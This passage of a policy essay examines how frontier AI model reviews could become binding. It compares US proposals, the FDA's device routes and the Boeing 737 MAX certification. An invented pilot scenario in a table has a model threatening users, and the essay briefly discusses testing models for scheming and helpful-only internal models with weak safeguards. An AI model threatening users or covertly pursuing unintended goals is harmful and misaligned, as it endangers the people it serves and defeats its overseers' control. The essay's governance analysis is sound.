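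The paper's claim that the export controls starkly contradict the order is less convincing, because the order's disclaimer limits only what its own section authorises and leaves the Commerce Department's existing export powers alone. The disclaimer therefore protects companies much less than it first appears to.

### Has anyone used the framework?

The administration finalised the framework by 3 August, roughly on time. It invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to discuss it the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). It did not publish the document, the test metrics or a start date, so small companies that haven't seen the framework can't prepare for its threshold. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted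 the framework published, and that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview.

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders don't know, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. No company appears to have said publicly that it submitted a model under the finished version. The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 predate it, so they show what the administration was willing to do but not how the framework works.

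The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit, can test models under a separate set of agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* says that CAISI can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Nothing made public about the agreements suggests that CAISI can block a release.

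At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, xAI, also signed a White House pledge centred on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines followed in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January, when the companies also "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish, and the pledges remain voluntary.

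### Three proposals in Congress

All three main federal proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but only one would require approval for every advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 4 December 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
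| Who tests the model | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval needed for each release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the SAFE AI Act, the evaluators would test models before both internal deployment and release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, while GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out within two months of each other.

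The FRONTIER Act has changed most. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), those could have included the frontier laws of all three states. Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* says this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, and let officials suspend a model's development or deployment. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

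None of the three bills is law. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the bills' chances of a hearing, but Trump could veto them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none.

### The case against compulsory approval

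OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that the government's process should not become "the long-term default" because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises" and others, including people who defend computer systems. Three years earlier, according to CSIS, OpenAI had advocated licensing for powerful models. The change may be self-interested, but the argument has some force, since a model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders from the day it is released.

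Stratfor warned that limits on release threaten to slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory". A 13-day wait is unlikely to do that, though a 90-day wait for every model might. Since 2023, China has also required a security assessment and registration for public AI services that could influence opinion. Those checks mostly concern political content, so they may do little to slow work on a model's other capabilities.

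The industry group NetChoice objected that the audits in the Great American AI Act "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Confidentiality rules could reduce this risk, as they do when regulators inspect banks. A constitutional objection is harder to answer. If courts treat a model's output as protected speech, a licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, and the government would have to justify each refusal of a license.

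The Center for American Progress worries more about abuse of power than about delay. It warns that a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor. This is a strong argument against the present arrangement, whose rules are not public, but a weaker one against requiring approval at all. The think tank itself wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict models temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

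Compulsory review before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so an agency with too few staff would either delay every release or approve models it had barely tested. The institute suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because it would have only about five frontier companies to cover. That favours the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, if Congress funds them, over the independent organisations in the other two bills.

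## What would make a frontier model review binding?

The most useful single change would be a release system that cannot serve a model to anyone outside the company without a signed review decision. Such a system would have blocked the India test, whatever anyone believed about the rule, if it had also covered Microsoft's servers. But a signature doesn't ensure that the review was good, so the other remedies matter too. US regulators have tried versions of several of them on medical devices and airliners, with mixed results.

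### Triggers that the launch team can't interpret

Referrals fail when the people who want to launch a product also decide whether the rule applies to it. The remedy is to base the trigger on facts someone else can check, such as how much computing power was used in training, when anyone outside the company first got access, or how many staff use the model. California already uses computing power to decide which models need a public report.

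The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on who classifies a change. Its new engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed. These details come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from a single sensor on each set off MCAS.

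A trigger such as "any new software that can move a flight control by itself" would have covered MCAS, whatever it was called. The equivalent for AI might be any model that can run commands on a computer without a person approving each one.

Factual triggers will cover some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones. A threshold for computing power can miss a small distilled model, or an old model that becomes much better at hacking once it has new tools. Reviewers therefore also need the power to open a case themselves. The main objection to a broad trigger is that it produces too many cases, so reviewers approve most of them without much thought. A common response is to create an easier route for products that resemble earlier ones, as US law does for medical devices.

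### Two routes for medical devices

The strict route, premarket approval (PMA), is mainly for high-risk devices and requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. The easier route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. A third, less-used route, De Novo, is for lower-risk devices that have no predicate.

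| Route | Submissions, year to September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 4,151 | 96% |
| PMA | 90 | 2% |
| De Novo | 69 | 2% |

The counts are from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*, and the 90 include some major changes to devices that already had approval. The counts exclude devices that need neither clearance nor approval, such as surgical gloves. *New Proposed Treatments for Pelvic Organ Prolapse* includes those devices and gives a split of about 60% 510(k), 10% PMA and 30% exempt.

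Most new devices probably are modest variations on old ones, so a 96% share isn't evidence of evasion. Full trials of each would be expensive and reveal little. But small differences can add up when each device needs to resemble only an earlier one. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that loose definitions have let the FDA clear significantly altered or even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

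The predicate may also be faulty. According to *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, 4.3% of 510(k) devices relied on a predicate that was itself under recall, and reliance on a recalled predicate was associated with a later recall of the new device. Recalls are fairly common in general. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covers 48,376 clearances from 2008 to 2023, about 11% of which ended in a recall. But many recalls are for minor faults, and only 11 of the 197 recalls of plastic surgery devices were in the most serious class. The 11% figure also doesn't show that the strict route would have done better.

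More worryingly, products that seem new also take the easier route. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) finds that a notable number of FDA-designated breakthrough devices reached the market through 510(k). *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all medical devices that use AI did too, although 510(k) clearance doesn't require a prospective test on people.

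OpenAI already has something like this route, since it lets a new release rely on an existing Safeguards Report. The device record suggests comparing each new model with the last one that had a full review, and closing the route whenever a serious flaw turns up in that earlier model.

The strict route also offers a way to handle updates. The FDA scales its review of an approved device to the size of the change, from a joint meeting for a minor design change to new clinical data for a major one. *U.S. FDA Issues 2025 Annual Report on Medical Device Regulatory Activities* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports 41 new PMAs in 2025 and 2,210 supplements to earlier ones. A regulator that wants to follow a product through its updates should expect far more work from changes than from new products. For AI, automated tests would have to do most of that work.

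### Reviewers who don't answer to the product side

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of its certification work. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated, and judged the result "catastrophic". Four of the employees acting for the FAA knew of this. No rule required Boeing to share it with the agency, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of the four did.

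The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight control software. It also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give enough independence to the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. A review can therefore follow every step and still fail if people who know about a problem have reasons not to mention it.

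AI companies' reviewers are at least as close to the product. At Amazon, senior leaders make the "go/no-go decision" on a model that crosses a critical threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon a score of 10% for having designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

A stronger arrangement would have the reviewers report to a board committee or an outside body, which would also set their pay and have sole power to dismiss them. Pay matters as much as the reporting line. After the crashes, Boeing reorganised the unit that did delegated work for the FAA, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'* reports that retaliation was still possible through salaries and furlough rankings. Employees interviewed by the FAA's expert panel, including some who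 did this delegated work, doubted they could report safety problems without retaliation.

Moving the work to a government agency would not guarantee independence either, since FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Reviewers further from the product may also know less about it. Another group of outside experts defended the FAA's use of company staff as part of the world's safest aviation system and opposed any move to "systematically dismantle" it, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. That is a good argument for leaving routine tests to company staff, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether a feature is new enough to need a closer look.

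The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final certificates for finished 737 MAXs in 2019. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee quotes the watchdog's advice to set "specific and measurable criteria" before returning such powers. In September 2025 the FAA began a sensible compromise, in which it and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) gave the job back to Boeing in July after eight months of comparable findings. Two checks of a finished aircraft are easier to compare than two judgments of a new design, but AI regulators could copy the method. Outsiders would repeat every second evaluation, and the company could go back to testing alone once the results matched.

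### A release that needs a signature

Each signed decision could be a digital file that lists the exact model version, the permitted users, any conditions and an expiry date. Servers would check the file before loading the model. At least one signatory would have to come from outside the product side. This would address both missed referrals and ignored refusals, because the model would stay unavailable until reviewers approved it.

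Aviation has a close equivalent in the airworthiness certificate, which every finished airliner must receive as the last stage of production. Because this step already existed, the FAA could take control of it in 2019 without inventing a new check.

The MAX had all its certificates, though, so a signature doesn't help if the signatory has outdated information. In March 2016, two Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and they did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. A decision on an AI model should therefore lapse when the model changes, unless the change falls within limits that the reviewers set in advance.

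Building the system would take some engineering, and a fault in it could block an urgent security fix. To reduce that risk, engineers should always be able to go back to an earlier approved version. A chief executive could still order staff to bypass the check, but they would have to do so deliberately, and nobody could skip the review unnoticed if the system automatically reported the bypass to the board and an outside body. Only a board or a regulator with the power to stop the release could make a refusal hold against a determined chief executive.

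### Waivers, published counts and penalties

A company needs to be able to make exceptions in an emergency, but exceptions tend to stay in place after the reasons for them have gone. The FAA excused Boeing from fitting the MAX with a system that helps pilots prioritise simultaneous warnings, after Boeing argued that this would be impractical and expensive. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner line without such a system, which might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both MAX crashes.

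A waiver for an AI model could expire after 14 days. The signatory's name and reasons could go to the board at once and to a regulator within a few days, much as Congress now receives notice of Pentagon waivers. But an expiry could cut off someone who depends on the model, such as a hospital under cyberattack. Officials might also renew waivers out of habit, so a second waiver should require a more senior signature.

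Published counts would help outsiders tell whether a rule is rarely triggered because it is seldom needed or because it is ignored. The FDA publishes totals for each route without revealing trade secrets, and it reports its own missed targets. It also counts requests for advice made before a formal application. It received 4,502 of these in the latest year, more than the number of 510(k) submissions. AI companies could publish the same figure, which would give some idea of how often reviewers influence a product early. Counts take little effort to publish, but a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year, so reporting even one refusal could reveal a secret product to rivals. Publishing the figures after a six-month delay would remove most of that problem.

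Counting cases doesn't help if a company leaves out those that never reached its reviewers. Employees are often the only people who know about these cases, so they need protection when they report them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds whistleblower protections in California's law but none in New York's. Protecting employees carries risks, since they may be mistaken or reveal secrets, but a confidential channel to a regulator limits both. Protection also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on a warning. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, emailed the programme's general manager about safety and asked for a meeting. He got one five weeks later, and Boeing kept increasing production. His warning was about manufacturing quality, so acting on it might not have prevented the crashes.

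Boeing paid $12 million in a 2015 settlement over earlier safety violations. It had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period when most of them occurred, so the penalty was like a $15 fine on an income of $100,000. Larger fines would raise the expected penalty in the referral model, but they also give a company more reason to hide a mistake, so the penalty should be much lower for companies that report themselves. Losing the right to do its own reviews may deter a company more, because it slows down every later product. The FAA took almost six years to start returning that right to Boeing for the MAX.

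### What researchers propose, and where they disagree

A rule that begins at public release misses models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper note that staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request, and that these versions can have access to the company's code or start training runs. The laws that cover internal use leave important terms undefined, such as how "extensively" a company must use a model. Internal models also change continuously, without the launch dates that would prompt a check, and regulators can't easily ask about models they don't know exist.

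*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes a review before internal use. The company would test whether a model schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and then limit which employees could use it and for what. One new internal body would oversee these decisions and another would do the technical monitoring. Selected government agencies would receive a system card before internal deployment.

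In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what developers should report about the capabilities, use, safeguards and governance of internally deployed models, partly in public and partly in private to regulators. Disclosure is a less ambitious goal, but it may have to come first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that outsiders know little about how companies make these decisions.

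The sharpest disagreement is about who can block a model's release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "release gate", where regulators could eventually authorise a high-risk model or require more tests and safeguards first. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer private auditors, partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Their auditors would examine the whole company, including internal deployment, and a finding would lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer held. None of their eight recommendations would give auditors a veto.

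These proposals can be combined, since a regulator could base its decision on an auditor's evidence. Only the release gate would stop a company whose leaders had decided to go ahead, but it would come too late to prevent harm from internal use. A reasonable combination would require a signed internal decision before staff use a model widely or let it work unattended, have auditors check a sample of those decisions, and let a regulator block outside release. Companies would object, with some reason, that experiments are hard to distinguish from internal use and that extra checks would slow research. A limit on the number of users, or on access to important systems, would at least be easier to apply than a rule that depends on what counts as "research".

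### A partner pilot under two rules

In an invented example, a developer plans to launch a new model on day 71, but a partner that runs a search engine wants to try it in one country from day 11. Under a weak rule, the product team must refer every frontier model to a review board before its "first release". Under a strong rule, nobody outside the developer can use a model unless the servers, including the partner's, find a signed decision for that version.

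| Day | Event | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The partner asks for the model | The product team decides that a pilot isn't a release | The request opens a case |
| 9 | Two days before the pilot | Nobody has tested the model for it | Reviewers finish quick tests and allow 2,000 users until day 30 |
| 11 | The pilot starts | 50,000 people can use the model | 2,000 people can use it |
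| 18 | The model threatens users who argue with it in the local language | The partner's help desk logs a software fault | The partner must tell the reviewers within a day |
| 19 | The threats continue | The pilot goes on | Reviewers withdraw the decision, and the servers stop the pilot |
| 45 | Launch review | The board tests in English and approves | The board also tests a retrained version in the local language |
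| 71 | Planned launch | The model launches with the flaw | The retrained model launches, perhaps a week late |
| 90 | Quarterly figures | One review, one approval | Two approvals, one withdrawal |

The weak rule misses the pilot on day 1, when the product team decides what "release" means without having to write the decision down. The board has no reason to test the model in the local language on day 45 because it doesn't know about the pilot.

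The strong rule covers the pilot, but its reviewers also miss the flaw at first because their quick tests didn't include the local language either. The limit on users and the duty to report complaints do the most to reduce exposure. The flawed model is available to 2,000 people for eight days instead of 50,000 people for sixty, or 16,000 user-days instead of three million. The drawbacks for the developer are a smaller pilot, an annoyed partner and possibly a later launch.

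The strong rule could still fail. If the partner already had a copy of the model on servers that didn't check for a decision, only the contract would prevent its use without one, and an auditor might find the breach months later. If the product manager could sign the decision, the pilot would go ahead much as it would under the weak rule, though the manager's name would be on file. The day 90 figures could also mislead, because a reader who saw only those would probably think the first developer was more careful.

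### Formality, rivals and outside reviewers

Broad triggers would turn review into a formality if every case got the same treatment. Most changes should get a short, automated check, and only a few should get a full review. The short check needs policing because teams will prefer it. Suppose 180 changes a year get the short check and six should have had a full review. If outsiders re-examined 30 of the 180 at random, they would have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the six. Brundage and colleagues also worry about checkbox audits, and would let auditors choose their own tests and measures.

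The worry that reviews would help rivals get ahead is harder to answer. The FDA took an average of 139 days to reach a decision on 510(k) submissions from fiscal 2024, and 302 days on PMA applications from 2023, including manufacturers' time. New frontier models come out too quickly for that timetable, so AI regulators should not copy it. They could start testing during training and give reviewers a deadline, without treating a missed deadline as approval. A rule that covered every developer in a country would remove much of the advantage of being careless there. Foreign rivals would still gain some time, which is a good reason to reserve full reviews for the few models that might be very dangerous.

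Skipping scrutiny can also cause delays. Boeing was racing to get the 737 MAX ready to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and its managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room. After the second crash, regulators grounded the plane, and it was still out of service 18 months later. People keep taking shortcuts because most don't end that badly.

The MAX is also evidence that outside reviewers may lack access or skill. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. Auditors of AI companies would therefore need to see original test data and interview staff, not just read the company's summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors view the most sensitive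 material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, and having audit firms work together to fill gaps in skill. To limit conflicts of interest, they suggest waiting periods between industry and audit jobs, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

One proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the proposal calls for the leading developers to reach the second soon. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so even good outside auditors still have to take some of what the developer tells them on trust.
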